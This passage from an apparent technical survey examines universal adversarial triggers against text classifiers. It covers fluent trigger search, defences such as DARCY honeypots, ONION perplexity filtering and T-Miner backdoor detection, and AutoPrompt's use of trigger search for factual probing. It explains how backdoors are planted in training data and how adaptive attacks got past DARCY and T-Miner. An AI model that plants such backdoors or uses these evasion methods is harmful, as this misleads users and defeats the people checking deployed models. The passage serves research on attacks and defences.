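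$$n_{j+1} = \Pi\big[\,n_j + \eta\,\nabla_{n_j}\mathcal{L}(F(t;x),\,y)\,\big].$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $x$ a text and $y$ its correct label, so the step raises the loss for that label. The projection $\Pi$ pulls the vector back whenever it moves more than a set distance from its random starting point, because the generator starts to write badly far from that point. Song and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 50 and chose 10, because a tighter limit weakened the attack and a looser one made the phrases unnatural.

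They ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points and kept the trigger with the lowest value of $m_1 + 0.05\,m_2$, where $m_1$ is the classifier's remaining accuracy and $m_2$ is the trigger's average loss per token under GPT-2. The second term barely weakened the attack. Without it, accuracy on positive reviews would have been 26.8% instead of 27.0%, but the GPT-2 loss would have been 8.80 instead of 6.85, which raises the perplexity from about 940 to about 6,600.

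### What the fluent triggers lost

Song and colleagues compared their triggers with those from the 2019 search. They gave both methods the same vocabulary and banned a list of sentiment words from the sentiment attacks. The table shows the classifier's remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column shows the best of 256 random phrases from the generator, as a control that uses no gradients.

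| Examples attacked | Words in trigger | No trigger | Fluent trigger | 2019 search | Random fluent phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 3 | 89.0% | 43.0% | 18.9% | 54.5% |
| Positive reviews | 8 | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| Negative reviews | 3 | 82.6% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 66.8% |
| Negative reviews | 8 | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 39.7% |
| SNLI contradictions | 3 | 79.8% | 54.6% | 47.2% | 58.0% |
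| SNLI contradictions | 8 | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% | 42.8% |

The fluent trigger is weaker in every row. On negative reviews, eight fluent words did about as much damage as three unconstrained ones. Entailment examples aren't useful for this comparison because even random phrases cut accuracy on them below 0.1%.

Crowd workers found the new triggers more natural. Shown one trigger of each kind side by side, they chose the fluent one 78% of the time and the 2019 kind 11% of the time. With the review attached, those figures were 61% and 22%. But when they judged texts singly, they called only 44% of the fluent attacks natural, compared with 23% of the 2019 kind and 83% of real texts. A grammatical fragment still looks odd in front of an unrelated review. The grammar-checker results add little because the sentiment triggers contain only 32 words in total, so one checker's error rates of 12.5%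 and 15.6% represent four errors and five errors.

Song and colleagues report "no inherent tradeoff" between naturalness and success, because the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.08) among their 256 candidates for one attack. But the same generator produced all of those candidates under the same distance limit, which had already restricted them to fairly fluent text. The comparison with the 2019 search shows the drawback of that restriction.

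### Why fluency costs strength

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers. If only 50 tokens can plausibly follow at each position after the first, about 3 × 10¹¹ remain. The strongest of these can at best match the strongest trigger in the full set, and it will usually be weaker.

A search can also penalise unnatural text by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(t) + \alpha\,P(t),$$

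where $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the attacker's loss, $P$ is low for fluent text and $\alpha$ sets the weight of fluency. Take a small weight $\alpha$ and a larger one $\beta$, and let $t_\alpha$ and $t_\beta$ be the best triggers under each. Since each trigger is at least as good as the other on its own score, adding the two inequalities gives $P(t_\beta) \le P(t_\alpha)$, and putting that back into the first gives $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(t_\alpha) \le \mathcal{L}_{adv}(t_\beta)$. A heavier weight therefore never makes the trigger less fluent and never makes it stronger.

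That holds for the true minimum, which real searches rarely find. In *LinkPrompt*, Xu and Wang (2024) added a fluency term to a trigger search on RoBERTa, based on the probability the model gives each trigger token after the ones before it. They then attacked six classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa. On each of the six datasets, some positive weight on the fluency term gave a more successful attack than a weight of zero. This doesn't contradict the argument, because a lower loss on the original model, where they ran the search, doesn't guarantee more success against the fine-tuned ones. They also tried several weights on each dataset, which gave the fluent version several chances to do better.

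Their triggers also show that text with high probability under a language model does not always read naturally. Many resemble web page menu labels or scraps of headlines, to which a language model assigns fairly high probability. ChatGPT rated them more natural than triggers from the unpenalised search in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the length, but Xu and Wang concede that the triggers fell short in human evaluations.

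Arockiaraj and colleagues combined two constraints in their 2026 study of film reviews. A filter allows only three-word triggers that follow common patterns of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The search then ranks candidates by how much they mislead the classifier, minus 0.00005 times their perplexity under GPT-2. Raising the perplexity from 100 to 1,000 lowers the score by only 0.045, while the classifier's loss ranges from 0 to 5. The perplexity term therefore mainly removes extreme gibberish, and the grammar comes mostly from the filter.

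The constrained search's triggers left the classifier with 4% accuracy on positive reviews and 12.1% on negative ones, compared with 8.6% and 9.3% for the unconstrained search. The unconstrained search could have chosen the same words, so it must have missed a stronger trigger for positive reviews. Both searches could use sentiment words, which Song and colleagues had banned, and the best triggers are openly insulting or admiring phrases.

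### Retraining on the triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues next tried to train the classifier to resist triggers that push its predictions for negative reviews toward positive. After each round of training, they searched for new triggers against the current model, added them to the start of training sentences and trained again. The 100 rounds took about two hours.

| Training data in later rounds | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy with triggers |
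|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original sentences, plus triggers on 60% | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original sentences, plus triggers on all | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only sentences with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

In their abstract, they report that accuracy rose from 12% to 48%. The 12% matches the accuracy under their fluent trigger in the earlier experiment, but the retraining experiment started from 3.0%. Even the best retrained model gets about half of the attacked reviews wrong. The small gain on clean reviews may be chance, since results varied considerably between runs.

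They conclude that the original weakness came from the dataset and not from the model. The model recovers only half its accuracy after 100 rounds, which is weak support for that conclusion. Another problem is that training on praise placed before negative reviews teaches the model to discount an opening verdict. Real reviewers often begin with one, and the study does not test whether the retrained model still classifies such reviews correctly.

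### Claims written around a trigger word

Many of the triggers that fool fact-checking models are negations, which can reverse a claim and so make the checker's new answer correct. To prevent this, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, added a term to the trigger search that rewards words that keep the altered claim close in meaning to the original. Like a weight on fluency, this term can't make the best trigger stronger, and it penalises the words that work by reversing the claim.

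A single trigger word added to the front of a claim still reads badly. Atanasova and colleagues therefore had GPT-2 write a whole new claim around the word, so that no awkward join would reveal the attack. This is less convenient for the attacker, who has to run the language model for each claim instead of pasting in a fixed phrase. The attack also depends on the language model preserving the label. If a claim that should be true comes out false, a fact checker that rejects it is correct.

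### Whether the right answer changed

When a phrase calling a film disgusting rubbish is placed before a sentence that praises it as surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph, Arockiaraj and colleagues count a "negative" label as a successful attack. This is defensible because the praise is unchanged and a reader may guess that someone pasted the insult on, but the text now contains two opposite verdicts. The crowd workers who labelled the film-review sentences used a slider with a neutral middle, and many would probably have put this text near it, so a classifier with only two labels has no clearly right answer.

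The gibberish triggers were better evidence of a flaw in this respect, because an actor's surname doesn't express an opinion. Banning sentiment words excludes only the words on the list. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, the 2019 search returned a trigger containing "riveting" despite the ban.

Fluent triggers raise the same doubt in entailment, because a trigger with more meaning will more often change the correct label. One three-word trigger from Song and colleagues, a statement that a man went to jail, cut accuracy on entailment examples to 0.06%. When it is added before "A man is making music", the premise about a guitarist on stage no longer supports the whole sentence. "Entailment" is then the wrong label, so most of the drop in accuracy may come from the model answering correctly.

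Human evaluations of these attacks need to ask the right question. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that raters may call two sentences similar just because few words differ, and propose asking directly whether the change preserved the meaning. Song and colleagues asked only which text looked natural. Word-swapping attacks show why it matters to ask about meaning too. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people rewrite texts to fool a sentiment classifier, and they succeeded about half the time. Other readers agreed that the sentiment had survived in only 58% of those successes, against up to 93% for the best automated attack.

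*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rescored attacks on fact-checkers in which a language model rewrites a false claim. One claim dated a 2007 film to 2010, and a rewrite corrected the year to 2007. The checker stopped refuting it, which the usual scoring counts as a success. *AtomEval* counts a rewrite only if it still makes the original false statement. In the worst case, where the rewriter removed or weakened details, the success rate fell from 78.40% to 0.27%, or one claim out of 375.

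Filters for perplexity and overall similarity missed many of these cases, since a fluent sentence with one changed detail can pass both. The perplexity filter cut the 78.40% only to 48.0%, and the similarity filter cut it to 32.0%. Other attacks held up much better. One set of GPT-4.1 rewrites fell only from 57.1% to 51.7%, so valid attacks do exist. The method for checking validity agreed with human judges 87.5% of the time, which is accurate enough for gaps as large as the first. Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 invalid rewrites to restore the original claim, and only 9 still fooled the checker.

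Mathematics avoids much of the problem, because an irrelevant sentence can't change the answer to a sum. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had one language model alter maths problems, without using gradients, until another got them wrong. But a check by hand found that only 60% of the altered problems that had misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 still asked the original question. From the successful attacks, they then picked out three additions that would fit any problem: advice about saving money, a remark about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer.

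On 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% includes every problem on which any of the three additions led to an error. Even with no attack, three independent tries at 1.5% each would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. Individually, the suggestive question doubled R1's errors, the savings advice multiplied them by 1.7, and the remark about cats left them unchanged.

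## Defending classifiers against triggers (2020 to 2022)

In some ways a trigger is easier to stop than an attack tailored to one text. A trigger is the same sequence every time, so a defender who recognises it once can block it everywhere. A plain search also tends to return improbable text, which a language model can flag. Because the search follows the gradient by a published procedure, a defender can predict it, and can run it before an attacker does or change the model so that the search leads to a harmless result.

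Human readers offer little protection against triggers. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Thai Le, Noseong Park and Dongwon Lee trained a fake-news detector that classified 75% of articles correctly. Adding a three-word trigger to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. When 78 people rated the articles for readability out of ten, the trigger lowered the average rating for 500-word articles only from 7.4 to 7.0.

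### Honeypots

Le and colleagues propose DARCY, a defence that builds honeypots into the classifier. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that attracts intruders so that a defender can observe them. A trigger search looks for the words that most reduce the attacker's loss, so DARCY trains the classifier to react strongly to a few words the defender chooses, called trapdoors.

To protect the label "positive", the program copies about a tenth of the negative reviews, adds a trapdoor word to each copy, labels the copies positive and trains on them along with the ordinary data:

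$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trap}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the altered copies count. The model learns that these words mean "positive", and a search for a trigger toward that label will probably find them or words close to them.

To choose a trapdoor word for a label, the program first trains the model for one ordinary round. It then puts candidate words in front of texts with other labels and picks the word that moves the model's last-layer output furthest from the typical output for those labels. Trapdoors must have similar embeddings if they share a label and distant embeddings if they don't. When Le and colleagues picked the words at random instead, the classifier sometimes failed to learn its task properly.

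A second, smaller classifier then uses the last-layer output for each incoming text to detect trapdoors. Exact word matching would miss cases where the search stopped at a neighbour of the trapdoor.

Le and colleagues tested a recurrent network, a convolutional network and BERT on four datasets. With five trapdoors per label, DARCY caught between 95.4% and 100% of attacked texts when the attacker didn't know about the defence. They report a false-alarm rate below 2% in most cases, but that holds for only seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The average is 3.1%, and the worst is 11%, for the convolutional network on AG's News. At that rate, if one story in a hundred carried a trigger, only about one in twelve flagged stories would be an attack.

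They also tried attackers with more knowledge, which few defences of the time did:

| Attacker | Share caught, one trapdoor per label | Share caught, more trapdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know of the defence | 79% to 100% | 95% to 100% with five |
| Avoids the search's top-ranked words | 2% to 88% | 72% to 100% with five |
| Knows of the trapdoors and builds an imitation detector | near 0% | above 98% with ten or more |
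| Has the real detector | falls sharply | falls sharply |

An attacker who combined the two middle strategies lowered the detection rate by up to 20% when there were five or fewer trapdoors, but had no effect when there were fifteen.

More trapdoors help, but they can also reduce performance on clean text. Le and colleagues report almost no such loss, but their tables of clean scores cover only one and five trapdoors per label. Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, found that 50 trapdoors lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by about 35 points. Their attack, which used the detector's output, lowered DARCY's detection rate by at least 40.8 points on recurrent networks and 90.6 points on convolutional ones, which fits the last row of the table. DARCY's protection therefore depends on keeping the detector secret, which is hard if attackers can submit texts and see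 which ones it blocks.

### Planted triggers and found triggers

DARCY's planting step uses the same method as a backdoor attack, but the defender carries it out. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a chosen phrase to part of the training data and gives those examples a wrong label. The trained model behaves normally until the phrase appears, then predicts that label. Victims can end up with such a model by downloading it, outsourcing the training, or training on data from untrusted sources.

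Planted triggers and universal adversarial triggers are both short sequences that change a classifier's prediction on almost any text. To plant a trigger, an attacker chooses the phrase in advance and needs access to the training process. Finding a universal adversarial trigger requires no change to the model, because the attacker searches for a phrase that already has this effect after normal training. Training a new model on clean data gets rid of a planted trigger, but the new model will usually have universal adversarial triggers of its own.

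### Deleting improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a filter against planted triggers that uses only the text. It measures the perplexity $p_0$ of a whole sentence under GPT-2, then removes each word in turn and measures the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

ONION scores each word by how much the text's perplexity falls when that word is removed. If a review has a perplexity of 300 with a stray word and 90 without it, the stray word scores 210. If removing an ordinary word raises the perplexity to 320, that word scores −20. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender uses clean text to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

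Across five backdoor attacks, three datasets and two kinds of model, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In tests of BERT on film reviews, ONION deleted the planted word from 690 of 912 reviews, and the attack still succeeded on 18% of those. It succeeded on all 222 reviews where the word remained.

The method did much worse when the planted trigger was a whole sentence. For BERT on film reviews, it cut the attack's success rate by only 24 points, compared with 62 when the trigger was a rare word. The words in a sentence make each other more likely, so deleting one at a time probably makes little difference.

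*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) tested a simpler version of ONION on both kinds of trigger, deleting any word whose removal lowers the perplexity. This filter greatly weakened triggers found by search, but planted ones still succeeded 87.9% of the time on a hate-speech dataset and 79.7% on film reviews. Accuracy on clean text fell by 5.0 and 2.5 points, more than with ONION's tuned threshold. Fluent triggers are also a problem for any such filter, since Song and colleagues chose theirs partly for low loss under GPT-2, the model ONION uses.

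### Making the model reveal its trigger

ONION checks each text as it arrives. Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, check the classifier itself before anyone uses it, and they need neither its training data nor any real text. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make up texts of 15 random words and let the suspect classifier label them.
2. Train a text generator to rewrite texts from one class so that the classifier puts them in another. Its loss rewards keeping most of the text, changing the label, and making the same change to every text.
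3. Collect the words that the generator adds, and keep the phrases that flip at least 60% of a set of made-up texts.
4. Compare the classifier's last hidden layer for each remaining phrase with its values for 1,000 random phrases that get the same label. If a phrase lies far from every cluster, report a backdoor.

The reward for uniform changes in step 2 pushes the generator toward a trigger, because a planted phrase works on every text. Without this reward, the method missed 16 of 50 backdoored models. Step 4 is needed because clean classifiers also have universal adversarial triggers, phrases that flip the prediction on most texts. These usually fall inside the clusters, while planted phrases fall outside them.

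Azizi and colleagues tested 240 backdoored and 240 clean classifiers, catching every backdoored one and wrongly flagging three clean ones. Their generator often recovered only part of a planted phrase, but one word of it, combined with other influential words, was enough to detect the backdoor.

All three false alarms were restaurant-review classifiers, and the phrases that caused them consisted of words of high praise, some of which appeared in 15% to 20% of the positive training reviews. The classifiers had learned these words from clean data about as strongly as they would have learned a planted phrase. In a test on 40 clean spam classifiers that even random changes easily fool, T-Miner flagged 16. Azizi and colleagues call this a side benefit because it reveals fragile models, but it is a 40% false-alarm rate for detecting tampering.

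The T-Miner paper also tested attacks designed to evade its method. The full method caught every backdoored model when the attacker split up the planted phrase, planted ten phrases at once, or trained the model to hide the phrase among ordinary ones. Backdoors that used very common words escaped in 25 of 150 models. This count understates the weakness, because in 63 of the 125 models caught, the generator had not recovered any planted word and T-Miner had flagged some other powerful phrase. Backdoors that worked less than 60% of the time escaped in 16 of 150 models, all of them hate-speech classifiers.

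### Training on triggers

A defender can also train the classifier to ignore triggers, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did with HotFlip's letter edits. But a model usually has many triggers of similar strength. Training on one teaches the model to discount those words, but a new search can still find others.

The most direct evidence comes from a retraining experiment by Arockiaraj and colleagues, in which the best model still misclassified about half of the attacked reviews after 100 rounds. In 20-round runs, accuracy under attack reached 11% to 23%, depending on the settings.

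Le and colleagues saw the same problem when they tried to detect triggers. To compare with DARCY, they attacked each classifier several times and trained a detector on the triggers they found. It caught 87% to 100% of new attacks on three of the datasets, but only 37% to 68% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They attribute the lower rate to the larger number of artifacts in that dataset, which a few searches can't cover.

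Training with noise in the embeddings, which needs no list of triggers, had mixed results against the attack by Peng and colleagues. On AG's News, three versions of this training raised a recurrent network's accuracy under attack from 52.6% to between 78% and 80%. BERT's accuracy was 32.9% without any defence and 44.6%, 58.5% and 19.4% with the three versions, so the third made BERT easier to fool.

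### Removing the artifacts

Wallace and colleagues showed that the words most associated with a label in SNLI's training data already work as triggers. Removing those associations should therefore disable many triggers at once, including ones no search has found yet.

*Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) distinguishes two ways of dealing with artifacts in training data. Researchers can drop the examples with artifacts, or they can keep the data and change the training so that the model relies on artifacts less. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) explains that cleaning the data is hard because new datasets are expensive and may contain new artifacts, while filtering leaves a subset that is useful for testing but hard to make large enough for training.

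*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses a model that sees only the hypothesis to adjust how much each example counts in the training loss. The classifier's agreement with that biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while its accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, going from 89.3% to 89.1%. But the biased model was only 45.8% accurate, whereas the simple hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues had reached 67.0% on the same dataset. The biased model evidently missed many of the artifacts, and this training can't reduce a classifier's reliance on cues that the biased model never learned.

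This approach would do little for a model like BiDAF on SQuAD, where no list of associated words accounts for the triggers.

### Attackers who adapt, and later models

The tests against adaptive attackers are uneven. DARCY and T-Miner faced several adaptive attacks written by their own designers, but other researchers later did considerably more damage to DARCY. Qi and colleagues ran the five backdoor attacks with their default settings, so none of the planted triggers had been chosen to get past a perplexity filter. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* that their later defence against planted triggers withstands attackers who train the model to disguise its internal features, but they too ran this test on their own defence.

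DARCY and T-Miner both rely on a fixed set of labels, so neither can be applied directly to a model that writes free text. The perplexity filter doesn't need fixed labels, and it has stayed in use the longest. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes the same word-by-word score for finding triggers in program code, and researchers also tried perplexity filters on chat models after 2023.

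ONION is now mostly a standard test that new backdoor attacks are expected to pass. In *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), it reduced the success of two word-insertion attacks by more than 47% on average. It reduced the success of an attack triggered by a particular sentence structure by only about 6%, since there is no stray word to delete. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION against backdoors in large language models, still using GPT-2 to compute perplexity. On AG's News, ONION left one attack with a success rate between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, while two others stayed above 98%.

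## AutoPrompt and the search for useful prompts (2020 to 2023)

The trigger search can also find a short token sequence that helps a model do its task, if the loss rewards the right answer for every input. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used this search to measure what BERT and RoBERTa had learned before any training on a particular task. Eric Wallace, the first author of the 2019 trigger paper, also co-wrote *AUTOPROMPT*.

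AutoPrompt was meant to be a cleaner test of a model's knowledge than the usual ones. When a model gets extra training on a task, a high score may reflect that training. When a small classifier is trained on the model's internal vectors, the classifier may itself have learned the task. A prompt adds no weights to the model, so a good score seemed to show what the model already knew.

### Filling in a blank

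BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict missing words in a text, so a researcher can pose a task as a text with a blank to fill in. AutoPrompt's template consists of the input, a few trigger tokens and a blank. For film reviews, the best RoBERTa prompt adds the trigger tokens "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and then the blank after every review.

The model then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. AutoPrompt turns these into a label by adding up the probabilities of a set of label words $V_y$ for each label $y$:

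$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x).$$

Suppose the words for "positive" are "marvelous" and "philanthrop", with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. The words for "negative" are "worse" and "incompetence", with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005. The total is 0.04 for "positive" and 0.015 for "negative", so the review counts as positive.

### The search loop

1. Fill every trigger position with the blank symbol.
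2. Pick one position and compute the gradient of the correct label's log-probability there, over a batch of training examples.
3. Shortlist the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated rise.
4. Put each of them in that position, run the model on a second batch, and keep the token that makes the correct labels most probable.
5. Measure the new prompt on held-out examples, then go back to step 2. At the end, return the best prompt from the whole search.

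AutoPrompt uses HotFlip's estimate but drops the term for the current token. The 2019 search used one gradient for a whole sweep of positions, whereas AutoPrompt computes a new one for each swap. Using a second batch to check candidates also helps avoid tokens that only suit the examples used to compute the gradient. Each step requires 10 to 100 exact checks, a number set by $k$. For film reviews, trying different settings took two days on eight graphics cards.

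### Choosing the label words

For facts, the label words are the answers themselves. For a label such as "entailment" there is no obvious word, so AutoPrompt picks the words automatically. It first runs the model on training texts and takes the vector $h$ that the model computes at the blank. A simple logistic classifier then learns to predict the label from $h$, which gives each label $y$ a weight vector $\mathbf{y}$ and a constant $\beta_y$:

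$$p(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot \mathbf{y} + \beta_y).$$

The language model similarly gives a word high probability at the blank when the dot product of $h$ with the word's output embedding is large. AutoPrompt therefore puts each word's output embedding into the classifier in place of $h$ and keeps the words that the classifier assigns most confidently to each label.

AutoPrompt found "Nobody" and "nor" for contradiction, but only word fragments and unrelated words for entailment and neutral. This may be why BERT's predictions of contradiction were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 54.4% for entailment and 36.8% for neutral.

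### Sentiment and entailment

For comparison, Shin and colleagues wrote one prompt by hand before running the search. It adds "this movie was" and a blank to the review, and its label words are "fantastic" and "terrible". The table gives accuracy on SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3% | 91.4% |
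| Classifier on the model's internal vectors | 83.4% | 88.8% |
| Model trained further on the task | 93.5% | 96.7% |

Part of AutoPrompt's lead comes from using more than one word per label, where the hand-written prompt had only one. In AutoPrompt's own tests, going from one word per label to three raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the number of trigger tokens made little difference.

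On an entailment dataset with equal numbers of the three labels, AutoPrompt reached 55.4% with BERT and 69.3% with RoBERTa, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On two other tasks, judging paraphrases and a harder kind of entailment, neither prompts found by search nor hand-written prompts did much better than chance.

AutoPrompt loses its advantage when the hand-written prompts are stronger. In *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wrote four to six prompts for each of six tasks, kept the best one, and compared it with AutoPrompt, a method that tunes continuous vectors, and ordinary training, using 8 to 1,000 examples per label. The hand-written prompt was best in 13 of 24 settings and AutoPrompt in none. With 100 examples per label on one entailment test, AutoPrompt scored 42.3% and the hand-written prompt 74.1%. They suspect that label words chosen from so few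 examples are unreliable. Because they also trained RoBERTa's weights along with each prompt, their test measures how useful the prompts are more than what the model already knew.

### Retrieving facts

LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, tests whether a model can complete facts such as "Dante was born in ___". It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth or native language, with up to 1,000 facts and one hand-written prompt for each relation. BERT got 31.1% of the facts right.

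In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued that such a score is only a lower bound, because a model may know a fact and still fail on a particular wording. BERT answered Intel when the prompt asked who "developed" DirectX, but correctly answered Microsoft when the prompt said "created". They collected other wordings from Wikipedia and generated more by translating prompts into German and back. The best single prompt for each relation raised the score to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many prompts raised it to 39.6%.

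AutoPrompt reached 43.3% with seven trigger tokens. For each relation, it searched using up to 1,000 facts that were not in the test. The search could not use proper nouns or correct answers from these facts as trigger tokens, so it couldn't simply write common answers into the prompt. AutoPrompt helped most with relations that are hard to put into words. For an athlete's position, the hand-written prompt said only that the person "plays in" some position, while the searched prompt contained "striker", "baseman" and "defensive". Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more facts than earlier tests had suggested.

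### Learned answers

That conclusion assumes that training facts reveal nothing about test facts. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the assumption is wrong for LAMA. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts for a relation is right 17.3% of the time, because some answers are very common. For example, 60% of the native languages are French. A word-counting classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name gets 24.6% without any language model. It learns that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

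To find out whether a prompt can exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the search on two copies of BERT whose knowledge they had removed, one by replacing only the embeddings with random numbers and the other by replacing all the weights. AutoPrompt still got some facts right with the first copy but none with the second. On the real BERT, it found prompts for six relations that made the model give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for "position held" contains the word "consecrated", and BERT answers "bishop" to every question. The ban on proper nouns and correct answers could not prevent this, because other words can also lead BERT to a common answer.

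They also tested their own method, OptiPrompt, which uses gradient descent to tune a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors added to a frozen model's input. The vectors don't have to match any token's embedding, so nobody can type a soft prompt as text.

Next, they split LAMA's facts into easy and hard ones. A fact counts as easy if the word-counting classifier or either of the two damaged copies of BERT could predict it after learning from the training facts. The rest count as hard.

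| Prompt | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompt by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. The split is imperfect, because BERT may have stored an easy fact, and a hard fact may still be guessable in a way the three models missed. But most of AutoPrompt's apparent gain in knowledge is on facts that can be guessed without knowing them. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point lead on the hard facts is better evidence that a different prompt can retrieve more of what a model has stored.

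Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) were harsher in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, concluding that earlier good scores came mainly from biased prompts that fit artifacts of the test data. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, measured this bias by replacing the subject with a blank. Given a prompt about religion and no subject, BERT answered "Christian" with a probability of about 90%. They then scored the top answer for each blank prompt as the reply to every question. On LAMA, this was right 5.2% of the time with the hand-written prompts and 13.5% with AutoPrompt. On a second dataset, in which all answers are about equally common, AutoPrompt's lead in ordinary accuracy shrank from 6.8 points to 0.6 (20.6% against 20.0%).

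In a related test, Shin and colleagues included a sentence stating the fact in the prompt, and BERT answered 90.7% correctly. When they randomly replaced the fact, for example by changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and searched for new prompts, the score fell to 56.4%. They took this to mean that many of the original answers came from BERT's stored knowledge and not from the sentence. The replacements probably also changed which answers were common, so some of the drop may have occurred because guessing a common answer worked less often.

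The objection is weaker for sentiment. Five tokens can steer a model toward one common answer, but they can hardly encode the sentiment of thousands of English words, so most of that information must come from the model. However, nobody ran the random-weight controls on SST-2, and the label words came from training examples.

Later tests of factual knowledge rely less on finding one ideal prompt. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) asked about each fact in many wordings and found that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has encoded, which it can reproduce in at least one suitable context, from facts it knows, which it can recall whatever the wording or direction of the question. Under these definitions, a correct answer to one prompt found by search doesn't show that the model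 knows the fact.

### Searching over probabilities

AutoPrompt changes one token at a time and has to run the model on every shortlisted candidate. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, an attack that changes all the tokens at once. It keeps a table $\Theta$ of scores, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Gradient descent adjusts these scores, which set the probability of each token at each position.

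Drawing a definite token would break the chain of slopes, so during the search GBDA feeds the model a blend of embeddings. The weight of token $j$ at position $i$ is

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)},$$

where $g$ is random noise and the temperature $T$ sets how sharp the blend is. With two tokens whose scores plus noise are 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token gets more than 0.9999, so the blend is almost a real token. Two further terms in the loss reward fluent text and closeness in meaning to the original. After the search, the program draws up to 100 real texts from the table and stops when one fools the model.

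GBDA attacks one text at a time, like HotFlip. It cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1% to 2.5%, but some of its successful attacks changed the correct answer. In one entailment example, it replaced "no" with "varying" in a sentence saying that no value had been assigned for pesticide levels, which reversed the claim. GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. It also has to adjust about 1.5 million numbers for a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000.

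### Small steps that add up

Soft prompts are much easier to search for than real text, and they work well on large models. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) found that on a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt did as well as retraining all the weights. But a soft prompt is useless to anyone who can only submit text, and rounding it to the nearest tokens doesn't solve this. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes that for any text, there is a soft prompt that rounds to that text and does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt.

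*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method that combines continuous and discrete search. PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt. At each step it rounds the copy to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the continuous copy.

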